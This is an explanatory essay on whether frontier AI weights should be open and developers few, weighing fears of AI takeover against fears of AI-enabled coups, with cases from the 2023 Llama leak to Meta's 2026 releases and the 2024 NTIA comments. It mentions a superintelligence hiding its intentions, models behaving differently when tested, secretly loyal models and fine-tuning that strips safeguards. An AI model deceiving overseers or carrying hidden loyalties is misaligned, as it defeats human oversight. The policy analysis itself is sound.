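# Open Weights and Centralized AI Development: How Fear of Misaligned AI and Fear of Concentrated Power Lead to Opposite Policies

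## Two AI risks and the policies they seem to call for

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Researchers, companies and governments have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether developers should release their strongest models this way, and about how many organizations should build such models at all. Among people who work on AI safety, those who most fear AI systems escaping human control tend to favor a small number of developers who keep their strongest models closed, while those who most fear a small group of people using AI to seize power tend to favor published weights, many developers and outside inspection. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes people who share goals such as democratic accountability and avoiding catastrophe but reach very different conclusions about what to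 do.

### Weights and degrees of access

A language model is a large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until the outputs are useful. These numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risk published in February 2026, but the finished weights are a set of files that can be copied cheaply.

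Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. They can keep it entirely in-house, as Google did with Flamingo, let the public use it through an app, or let programmers send it requests from their own software. Some also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse, cut off an account and fix a fault for everyone at once. Vetted access gives selected outsiders, such as auditors or government testers, more access than the public has, sometimes as one stage in a release to progressively larger groups. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone with suitable hardware can hold a complete copy. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so "open source" is usually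 the wrong name for them.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but nobody can reverse the release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the files can still run them or post them elsewhere. They can also remove the model's safeguards, because its refusal to help with a crime comes from training, and more training can remove it at little cost. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They have little confidence in license terms, and mention the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

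A thief can still copy closed weights. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### The argument from misalignment

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The outcome people fear most from misalignment is AI takeover, also called loss of control, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

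The argument for restriction starts from the claim that a strong enough model with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but an AI takeover would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. There might also be no warning. Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, as any clever adversary would. If he is right, the safety work has to succeed before the first serious failure.

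Every additional developer then adds a chance of error. Suppose that each project carries a 5 percent risk of building a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. With *n* projects, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent for one project, about 14 percent for three and about 23 percent for five. These numbers are only an illustration. The argument depends on the assumption that one failure is fatal however well everyone else does. Someone who expects well-behaved AI systems to detect and contain a badly behaved one has no reason to accept that assumption, and may think that more projects give more chances for somebody to solve alignment and show the others how. It is also doubtful that the risks are independent, because companies that use similar methods will probably make similar mistakes. In that case, the fifth project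 adds less risk than the formula implies.

Competition could also make each project riskier. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson explain why in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which is about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. A project with close rivals has a reason to neglect safety. It will also find it hard to pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when they think a pause would be especially valuable. They do not advocate restriction, and they list forces that counter these pressures: regulation can slow several companies at once, and companies may compete to look responsible by publishing safety research or scrutinizing each other's systems.

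On the misalignment-first view, open weights make all this worse because nobody can monitor or recall the copies. A company that discovers a dangerous tendency in a closed model can withdraw it. If the weights are public, the company can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch. Some proposals for managing catastrophic risk depend on being able to shut down a misaligned model, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) grants that open weights make this harder. Good initial training does not solve the problem either, because anyone can download the model and retrain it, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

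It follows fairly directly that developers should keep their strongest models closed and that there should be few frontier developers, meaning organizations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The extreme case is centralization, which in the strict sense means that only one project trains new frontier models from scratch. A licensing rule that several companies must satisfy is not centralization in this sense, though critics expect it to push development in that direction.

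### The argument from power

Power concentration means that a small group of people gains so much control over politics, the economy or the use of force that others cannot check it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, this can happen even when the AI behaves just as its operators intend. Fully solving alignment would therefore not remove this danger, and could increase it, because an AI system that reliably does what it is told is more useful to someone trying to seize power.

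Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest statement of the argument. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to carry out orders, officials have to administer them and workers have to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Mature democracies rarely see coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Hadshar said more broadly in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all require many willing people, which limits how crazy the project can be.

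AI that surpasses human experts could remove the limit. Its owner can make more workers by copying files and paying for computing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Someone who can staff an army and a civil service this way no longer has to persuade soldiers or civil servants to cooperate, and strikes lose their force because the strikers can be replaced. Only part of the army would have to consist of machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. On this argument, someone with sole control of the strongest AI might not need anyone else's consent.

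Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three factors that would raise the risk of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems in the army or the government openly obey a particular leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, while nobody settles what the robots should do when an order is illegal. The second is secret loyalty, where someone deliberately makes a model that advances a particular actor's interests and does not disclose it. They consider executives at a leading AI company the most likely to do this. The third is exclusive access, where only one person or a small group can use the strongest capabilities, for instance in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Rising costs could cause this by driving competitors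 out. It could also happen inside a single company, once AI systems have replaced most of the researchers who now need access to do their jobs.

These factors feed one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could plant loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss.

Forethought's recommendations are almost the opposite of the previous argument's. AI companies should share their capabilities with several independent parties and disclose what their models can do and who is using them. Governments should avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Forethought allows this exception because it accepts that merging projects could reduce racing and make it harder for foreign powers, or the AI systems themselves, to steal the weights. These are the misalignment camp's main reasons for centralizing, but Forethought thinks the danger of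 a coup counts heavily against doing so.

An obvious objection is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including many people who are powerful today, so they should be expected to resist it. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar answers that AI may move faster than institutions can respond, that people may not notice what is happening until late, and that large returns on capital may buy off much of the existing elite. These are plausible ways for resistance to fail, but they are conjectures about an unprecedented situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies the same gap: concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and the argument still needs an explanation of why the usual means of correction would fail.

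### Where misuse fits

Much of the case against open weights is about misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, rather than either of these two dangers. For example, a terrorist might strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and get its help with a pathogen. This would not be misalignment, in which a system does something that nobody asked for, because the model would be doing what the terrorist asked.

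The technical literature on open weights is mostly about misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) links powerful downloadable models to many misuse incidents and warns that the risk spreads across borders irreversibly once the weights are released. Tse and colleagues list misuse and accidents among the risks of open release but omit loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Their framework deserves some caution here because one of the two organizations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models. Still, the omission has some justification. Open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, so a dangerously misaligned system would probably appear first inside a closed company.

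Openness and misalignment are somewhat connected. Özcan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without the user intending or noticing it. Developers who build on an open model also inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to evade monitoring. But these are weaker reasons to keep weights closed than the evidence on misuse, and someone can fully accept the argument about misuse while thinking AI takeover is a fantasy.

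A coup is also a kind of misuse. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one amounts to telling it to go and do something harmful, and from then on it looks much like an AI that decided to do so on its own. The defenses also overlap, since searching for a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model resembles searching for a model that is waiting to change its behavior.

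For policy, Ngo cares more about the size of the actor than about whether the risk is misalignment or concentrated power. People who fear small actors worry about decentralization, and people who fear large ones worry about centralization. In Ngo's example of bioweapons, open weights look reckless if the danger is terrorists. But states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, so a person who fears state programs may want open models for defense. On this account, the distinction between misalignment and concentrated power is only a rough proxy for the size of the actor, and relying on it will sometimes lead to the wrong answer. A misaligned AI might be running on one obscure server or throughout a major military, and these call for different precautions.

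### Open weights and the number of developers

Open weights and a plural market are separate policies, though people often treat them as one. Several companies can compete at the frontier while all keeping their weights closed, and a single project could do all the training from scratch and still publish the weights. Forethought's 2024 note describes arrangements in between, including two that don't require publication. In one, a central project trains the models, and private companies fine-tune them and sell access. In the other, the leading developer has to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one.

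Publishing a model also spreads less power than it may seem to. The lag of 3 to 12 months keeps the strongest capabilities exclusive for at least that long, and Forethought warns that a delay of months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that running a model at scale takes specialized computing clusters that most actors cannot afford, so releasing weights is not equivalent to spreading capability on a large scale. The need for hardware also limits who can misuse a published model. For the largest open models, Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk to come mainly from malicious actors with substantial resources.

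Some critics of concentrated power propose alternatives to open weights. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) rejects unconditional openness and calls for a research commons with enough resources to compete. Asawa and Gonzalez want public-interest institutions that work at the frontier of AI and share knowledge without always releasing weights.

### The charge each side makes against the other

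The misalignment-first camp, and people who worry mainly about terrorism, reply to the power-first camp that any measure giving more people access to strong AI also arms some very dangerous ones. Where attack is easier than defense, they argue, adding defenders does not restore the balance. The Centre for the Governance of AI made a careful version of this claim, quoted in an overview of the debate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It said that open release of software has usually done more good than harm, but that the risks of some highly capable models in the near future may be extreme enough to reverse that. The evidence for such risks has grown since. By July 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI had surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and users could consistently get around the safeguards.

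The opposing concern is that restricting access to AI for safety concentrates power in those who control it. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep people away from the model and offer them a narrow service instead. But some people will still have the full model, and if AI becomes very powerful, they will gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, including governments. Ambitious people will then try to steal the weights or get jobs that give them access. A licensing board with the final say over who may build frontier models could itself be the most powerful group in the world.

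This is a strong reply to someone who worries about misuse. It is weaker against misalignment, because Howard also holds that models only calculate, so developing one does no harm until someone uses it. A person who fears takeover rejects that premise, since an AI agent working inside its developer's own systems might do damage before any release.

Critics can make Howard's charge without playing down the dangers. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. Asawa and Gonzalez see the problem as one of incentives. The frontier companies know best what their models can do, but they also stand to gain from rules that limit competition, so outsiders can neither dismiss their warnings nor take them at face value.

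### The prediction

If people's policy views follow the logic of the two arguments, the risk they rank first should predict the policies they support. People who rank AI takeover first would favor closed weights and fewer frontier developers, while those who rank power concentration first would favor open weights, more developers and outside inspection.

There is some reason to expect this. CSET observes that the effects of open models are often ambiguous or hard to measure, and that people facing this uncertainty tend to focus on the benefits or risks tied to the issue they already prioritize. Hadshar and Davidson, for example, lean against a single Western project because of the risk of concentrated power. They disclose in Forethought's note that they put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and that a higher estimate might change their conclusion.

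CSET also gives a reason to doubt the prediction: some people who put safety first favor open models, because more outsiders can then find the faults. The cases from 2023 to 2026 would count against the prediction if people supported the opposite policy from the one their stated priority implies, or if people with the same priority supported opposite policies. Commercial interests make the cases harder to interpret, because companies that sell access to closed models have a motive to stress the dangers of release, and companies that give away their weights have a motive to stress the dangers of monopoly.

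## Meta's Llama releases in 2023, the protest and the open letter

Meta announced its first Llama language model in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and passed its vetting. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. Guzman (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and deploy it however they wished. Guzman cites Vice's judgment that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak.

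The leak exposed a weakness in sharing weights only with trusted people, a compromise that might otherwise appeal to both sides. Every recipient gets a complete copy, and any one of them can pass it on. A developer can avoid this risk by having researchers use the model on the developer's servers, but they then see only what the developer chooses to show them.

In July Meta dropped the application process, and on July 18 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Llama 2 would be free for research and commercial use. In *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, Confino (2023) contrasted this with OpenAI, which used to publish its models but later decided this was "just not wise". Meta had commercial reasons for releasing its models openly. Its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models, but Fortune (2026) reports that Llama set Meta apart from them and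 gave it influence over what outside developers built.

### The protest at Meta's office

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought Meta's policy was reckless. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) invited people to gather outside the company's office at 250 Howard Street on the afternoon of September 29. Elmore called on Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for any harm its models caused. According to the notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore singled out Meta because it planned to keep publishing weights, unlike the other leading labs. The protest went ahead, and beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* quotes IEEE Spectrum's report from the following week.

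Elmore argues that a safety measure anyone can remove gives no protection, so a published model is as dangerous as its capabilities allow. Elmore concludes that Meta should change its policy before it releases future models, because those will have more dangerous capabilities.

But the announcement also called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe", and one reader objected. The reader wrote that the models of 2023 were nowhere near as dangerous as most people in AI safety feared, and that the protest would sound like a complaint about chatbots saying bad things. The reader thought it would be better to protest against the policy because of what later models might do, and also wanted Elmore to change a line that accused Meta of free-riding on the open-source community's goodwill.

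Meta could have met Elmore's main demand by training exactly the same models and keeping the weights private. The demand did not concern the number of developers, and someone who worries mainly about concentrated power would have considered private weights worse than released ones.

### The case for holding some models back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made a more guarded case for restriction in the month of the protest. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they judged, as mentioned earlier, that the risks of some highly capable models in the near future might outweigh the benefits of openness. Without asking for a ban on open models, they recommended that developers assess the risks before publishing and withhold the weights, at least at first, if the risks are extreme.

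They also addressed the common argument from software that publishing code helps defenders because more people can find and fix bugs. A software bug can usually be patched, and users can install the patch quickly, but a flaw in a language model may have no clean fix. Some of the harms also occur outside software. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the remedy might be a vaccine that takes months or years to develop and distribute.

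Seger and colleagues grant that openness has large benefits, and they look for a safer way to achieve each one. Outsiders can examine a published model and find problems that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. As a substitute, a developer could give auditors and academics deeper access than ordinary customers get, pay people who report dangerous behavior, and release the model in stages. Openness also speeds up useful work by letting more people build on a model. Companies and governments could instead fund safety research and beneficial applications directly. Finally, publishing weights takes some control over AI away from a few large companies. Substitutes for this include sharing the profits more widely and giving the public a say in how models behave.

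There are fairly convincing substitutes for the outside inspection that open weights allow. An auditor with good access can learn most of what a downloader could, provided the company agrees to give that access or a law requires it. The substitutes for distributed control are much weaker. A company that shares its profits or consults a citizens' panel can stop when this becomes inconvenient, and so can a government, but nobody can take back published weights. Elmore was protesting against this irreversibility, but for people who fear concentrated power it is one of the main attractions of open release.

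### Concentrated control as a safety problem

Critics had been making the opposing case since the spring. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the danger is instead the people who control it.

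Howard developed this into *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that July. The title refers to the Enlightenment, which he credits with spreading knowledge and political power to ordinary people, often despite objections from elites who thought them unfit for either. He feared that proposals to license AI developers and monitor their work would undo some of those gains. He was responding in part to a paper on regulating frontier AI whose lead author, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, also worked on Seger and colleagues' paper.

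Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and would probably still fail to keep strong models out of dangerous hands. He thought governments have to balance defending society with "empowering society to defend itself", and that the licensing proposals neglected the second task. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and support open models, so that many people could study the dangers and work on defenses.

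Howard also wanted responses that can change as people learn more. That is hard to reconcile with open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Howard could answer that a small group with exclusive control of powerful AI would be just as hard to dislodge. Choosing between these arguments requires judging which irreversible mistake is more likely.

On October 31, 2023, many prominent people in technology signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. They included Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and so had an obvious stake. The statement was deliberately timed for the day before governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI on October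 30, and Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) later called that week an important moment in the debate.

The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of closed models. They argued that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer, and called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They said openness would help independent researchers understand the risks, help regulators monitor large systems, and help new companies enter the market.

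A developer can withdraw a closed model that people abuse, which weakens the comparison with closed models. However, the signatories wanted investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, and Seger and colleagues would not have objected to most of that. The statement did not call for every model to be published. The two groups differed mainly over whether a developer should have to justify publishing a powerful model or others should have to justify stopping it.

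### EleutherAI and Connor Leahy

Elmore worried about uncontrollable AI and wanted the weights kept closed, while Howard worried about who would control AI and wanted them open. Both fit the expected pattern, but EleutherAI fits it less neatly.

Volunteers founded EleutherAI in 2020 to build open equivalents of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through its own service. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, was already worried about misaligned AI, and in 2021 he defended the project as a contribution to safety. He thought alignment researchers needed to look inside models like GPT-3, but those outside a few companies could only send them questions. The added danger seemed small because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, so any well-funded organization could copy it, and because models of that size were too weak to threaten human control.

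Some of the research that followed would have been very hard to do with closed models. In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with the training data and 154 saved versions of each model from successive points in its training. Researchers could therefore watch an ability or an unwanted behavior develop and look for its cause.

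By then Leahy had left to run Conjecture, an alignment company, and wanted much stricter limits. Leahy signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that governments should cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. EleutherAI continued to support openness. APH Networks' *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models* lists it among the backers of a later letter, in which Mozilla and nearly 50 organizations and researchers urged the US Commerce Secretary to support openness and transparency in AI.

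Leahy's main concern seems to have been the same in 2021 and 2023, yet it led to nearly opposite policies. The early argument for open weights depended on the models being weak. Once Leahy expected the next ones to be dangerous, the benefit to researchers no longer justified the risk. It would therefore have been hard to predict Leahy's view of open weights from a fear of AI takeover without also knowing how close Leahy thought the danger was.

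### The dispute over pandemic agents

In 2023 nobody had good evidence on how close the danger was. The most vivid attempt to provide some was a hackathon on misuse that Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) organized for *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people and which scientists have since reconstructed.

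The participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model. The "Base" version still had Meta's safeguards, while the "Spicy" version had been further trained to remove them. The Base model usually refused to help, but the Spicy model gave some participants nearly all the key information they would have needed to get the virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release.

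The hackathon supports one part of this conclusion much better than the other. It showed that retraining could turn a model that refused into one that helped, and Gopal and colleagues note that people had done this to some published models within days. How useful the help was is much less clear. In the team's tests, the Spicy model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, but only if the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes. One critic pointed out that such a user probably knows much of the answer already.

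In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attacked the wider body of evidence after checking every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against powerful open models. 1a3orn thought none of them supported the paper's conclusion well. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest went back to a single experiment with no control group, so the long list of citations gave only an illusion of evidence.

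The hackathon had the same gap, because Gopal and colleagues had no comparison group looking for the same information with an ordinary search engine. Papers on the 1918 virus are public, so nobody can tell whether the model helped the participants or merely repeated what they could have found on Google. The hackathon therefore didn't measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Marginal risk became central to the US government's consultation on open weights in 2024.

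Members of the team conceded that, without the comparison, their results did not show that the open models of the day made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely. But they stood by their main point, which was about more capable and more accurate future models.

That was a reasonable position, though it made the paper more of a forecast than an experimental finding. The forecast about capability has held up fairly well, since AI had passed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological misuse by July 2026. But those benchmarks don't measure what happens when an amateur tries to make a virus. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most, and a typical mass killer has no particular expertise. 1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, but the worry about where the models were heading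 may still have been justified.

### Meta's release policy in 2026

As of December 2026, Meta still releases the weights of some of its leading models but now offers its most capable ones as a service.

Zuckerberg's public position in 2024 was close to Howard's. He wrote that open-source AI was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By July 2025, however, he was saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

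The policy changed in April 2026, when Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new family. Meta used the model in its own products and gave only selected partners a private preview through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. According to Fortune (2026), this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, although Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. For this model, Meta did what the 2023 protesters had asked, though there is no sign that they influenced the decision.

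Meta returned to open releases on August 10, a few weeks after it signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes the model's license as permissive and notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with its rivals. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* assumes that Meta changed course because its AI strategy was not working.

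On the same day, Zuckerberg set out a theory of safety based on the balance of power in *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He made the same argument about cybersecurity, business and AI itself. If billions of people had agents that served their different goals, and several labs trained models with different values, he argued, the systems would check one another. In his view, the most dangerous course would be for a leading lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself, even in the name of safety.

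The lawyer is a convenient example because a court case has two sides and a judge. In bioterrorism, giving everyone the same expertise does not protect the victims of whoever strikes first. Zuckerberg replies that society should control the physical materials and develop treatments faster, and that the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. But by then the model that made the first case possible could already be on many other people's computers.

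Zuckerberg also admits that an AI system that can improve itself might become so efficient that it has more intelligence than everyone else combined, even with a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. This is unlikely to reassure someone who fears AI takeover, since every leading lab would be running the process that could produce one.

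The essay promises to make advanced AI widely available, but it says only that Meta will release "some" open-source models and does not commit the company to publishing its best ones. A company can also make AI widely available through a closed model that anyone may pay to use. Meta's October releases followed that pattern. On October 12 Meta introduced its most capable models through its API and its coding product, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later it published the weights of an older line, as described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, runs on a pair of high-end desktop computers and has a license with some commercial restrictions. Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public, and says that it met the company's thresholds for release.

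Meta probably considers more than danger when it decides how to release a model. In November it launched Muse Ember, a small and very cheap model, through its paid API, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

Meta has a formal process for weighing the risks. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. This limits one person's discretion, but perhaps only weakly, because Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and shareholders elect the directors.

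## The US consultation on open weights in 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and write a report for the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's office for telecommunications and internet policy, was responsible for both. On February 21, 2024, it published about forty questions and asked for answers by March 27.

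NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concerned a class of models defined in Executive Order 14110. These models have at least tens of billions of parameters, handle many kinds of task, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The consultation's scope therefore allowed for AI takeover as well as misuse. NTIA also raised a milder form of the concern about concentrated power, writing that innovation could suffer if only a few organizations had access to these models, and that open models could help people resist authoritarian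 regimes.

### What the commenters wanted

The fear of takeover was clearest in the comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) thought existing models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. For later models, it wanted to set a precedent that developers would publish weights only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm.

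MIRI doubted that anyone could have such confidence about a powerful model. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called trying to do so a "fun guessing game". Testing afterward cannot rule out dangerous abilities either, because users keep finding new prompts, tools and training methods that make the same model more capable. A model might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, and MIRI cited an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even if researchers could show that a model lacked some dangerous ability, anyone with the weights could try to add that ability through further training.

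MIRI therefore wanted regulators to act on forecasts. The executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most advanced models, but MIRI noted that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, so the new model would fall below a fixed threshold.

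But MIRI also accepted that closed weights make outside safety research harder, and saw this as a reason to make current models more open. For stronger models, it suggested that the government fund ways for researchers to study their internals without receiving a copy of the weights.

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended improving forecasts of highly capable AI and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) concentrated on biology and described the case of Evo, a model trained on DNA whose developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of one such virus. That virus is not known to cause disease, but the case showed how easily a user can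 train a model on data its developers deliberately left out.

OpenAI (2024) was worried about catastrophic misuse and cited its own experience. It had published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 after finding no significant misuse during a gradual release. It then sold access to GPT-3 through an API, partly for revenue and partly so that it could respond to abuse. Control over access had allowed OpenAI and Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models.

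OpenAI wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks before releasing any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether open or closed. It thought cheaper models should be exempt, because the tests could take up much of a small developer's budget. For an open release, it wanted the tests to cover what a malicious person could do by retraining the model. OpenAI followed this advice in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It trained the larger model to be better at biology and hacking, and found that the model still fell short of the level the company treats as high-risk.

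The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, saw more danger in hasty regulation. CDT (2024) argued that the market for closed models tends to become concentrated because the computing infrastructure is so expensive. A handful of companies could then decide what knowledge and expression people can get from AI, which would give them undue power over politics and culture. CDT also thought closed weights make outside inspection harder. For instance, researchers studying racial bias could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely next pieces of text.

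CDT questioned whether removable safeguards distinguish open models from closed ones. It cited a study in which researchers largely undid the safeguards of both the open Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning each on fewer than a hundred harmful examples. This is a good point about the models of 2024, but a closed developer can strengthen its safeguards after people misuse a model. CDT acknowledged that Microsoft tightened its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift.

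Other groups put openness first. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, wanted open models to offset the growing power of a few closed-model companies. Mozilla (2024) argued that openness spurs competition, spreads AI's benefits through the economy and advances science. Mozilla and CDT had organized the letter to the Commerce Secretary mentioned earlier, which the R Street Institute published as *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. Its signatories conceded that openness sometimes makes the risks worse, but warned against blunt restrictions such as broad export controls.

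The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes many more comments, including those from EleutherAI and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. The table compares seven of them.

| Commenter | Main concern | Main request | View of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Loss of control over future models | Publish weights only with confidence that they are safe, and set thresholds by forecast | Discussed access for researchers, but not the power of developers |
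| OpenAI | Catastrophic misuse | Test very expensive models before any release, and strengthen society's defenses | Favored many developers for the sake of innovation |
| CDT | Broad regulation based on speculative risks | Show that openness adds risk before restricting it | Feared a few companies controlling markets, knowledge and speech |
| Open Technology Institute | Dominance of closed systems | Coordinate federal agencies in support of open models | Made this a central reason for openness |
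| Mozilla | Weaker competition and science | Judge open models by the risk they add | Wanted the benefits of AI spread widely |
| EleutherAI | Costly restrictions that achieve little | Support open models | Wanted people who deploy a model to have more control over it |
| The Future Society | Dangerous models, but also excessive regulation | Set risk categories, thresholds and required safeguards | Feared that strict rules would concentrate the market and weaken oversight |

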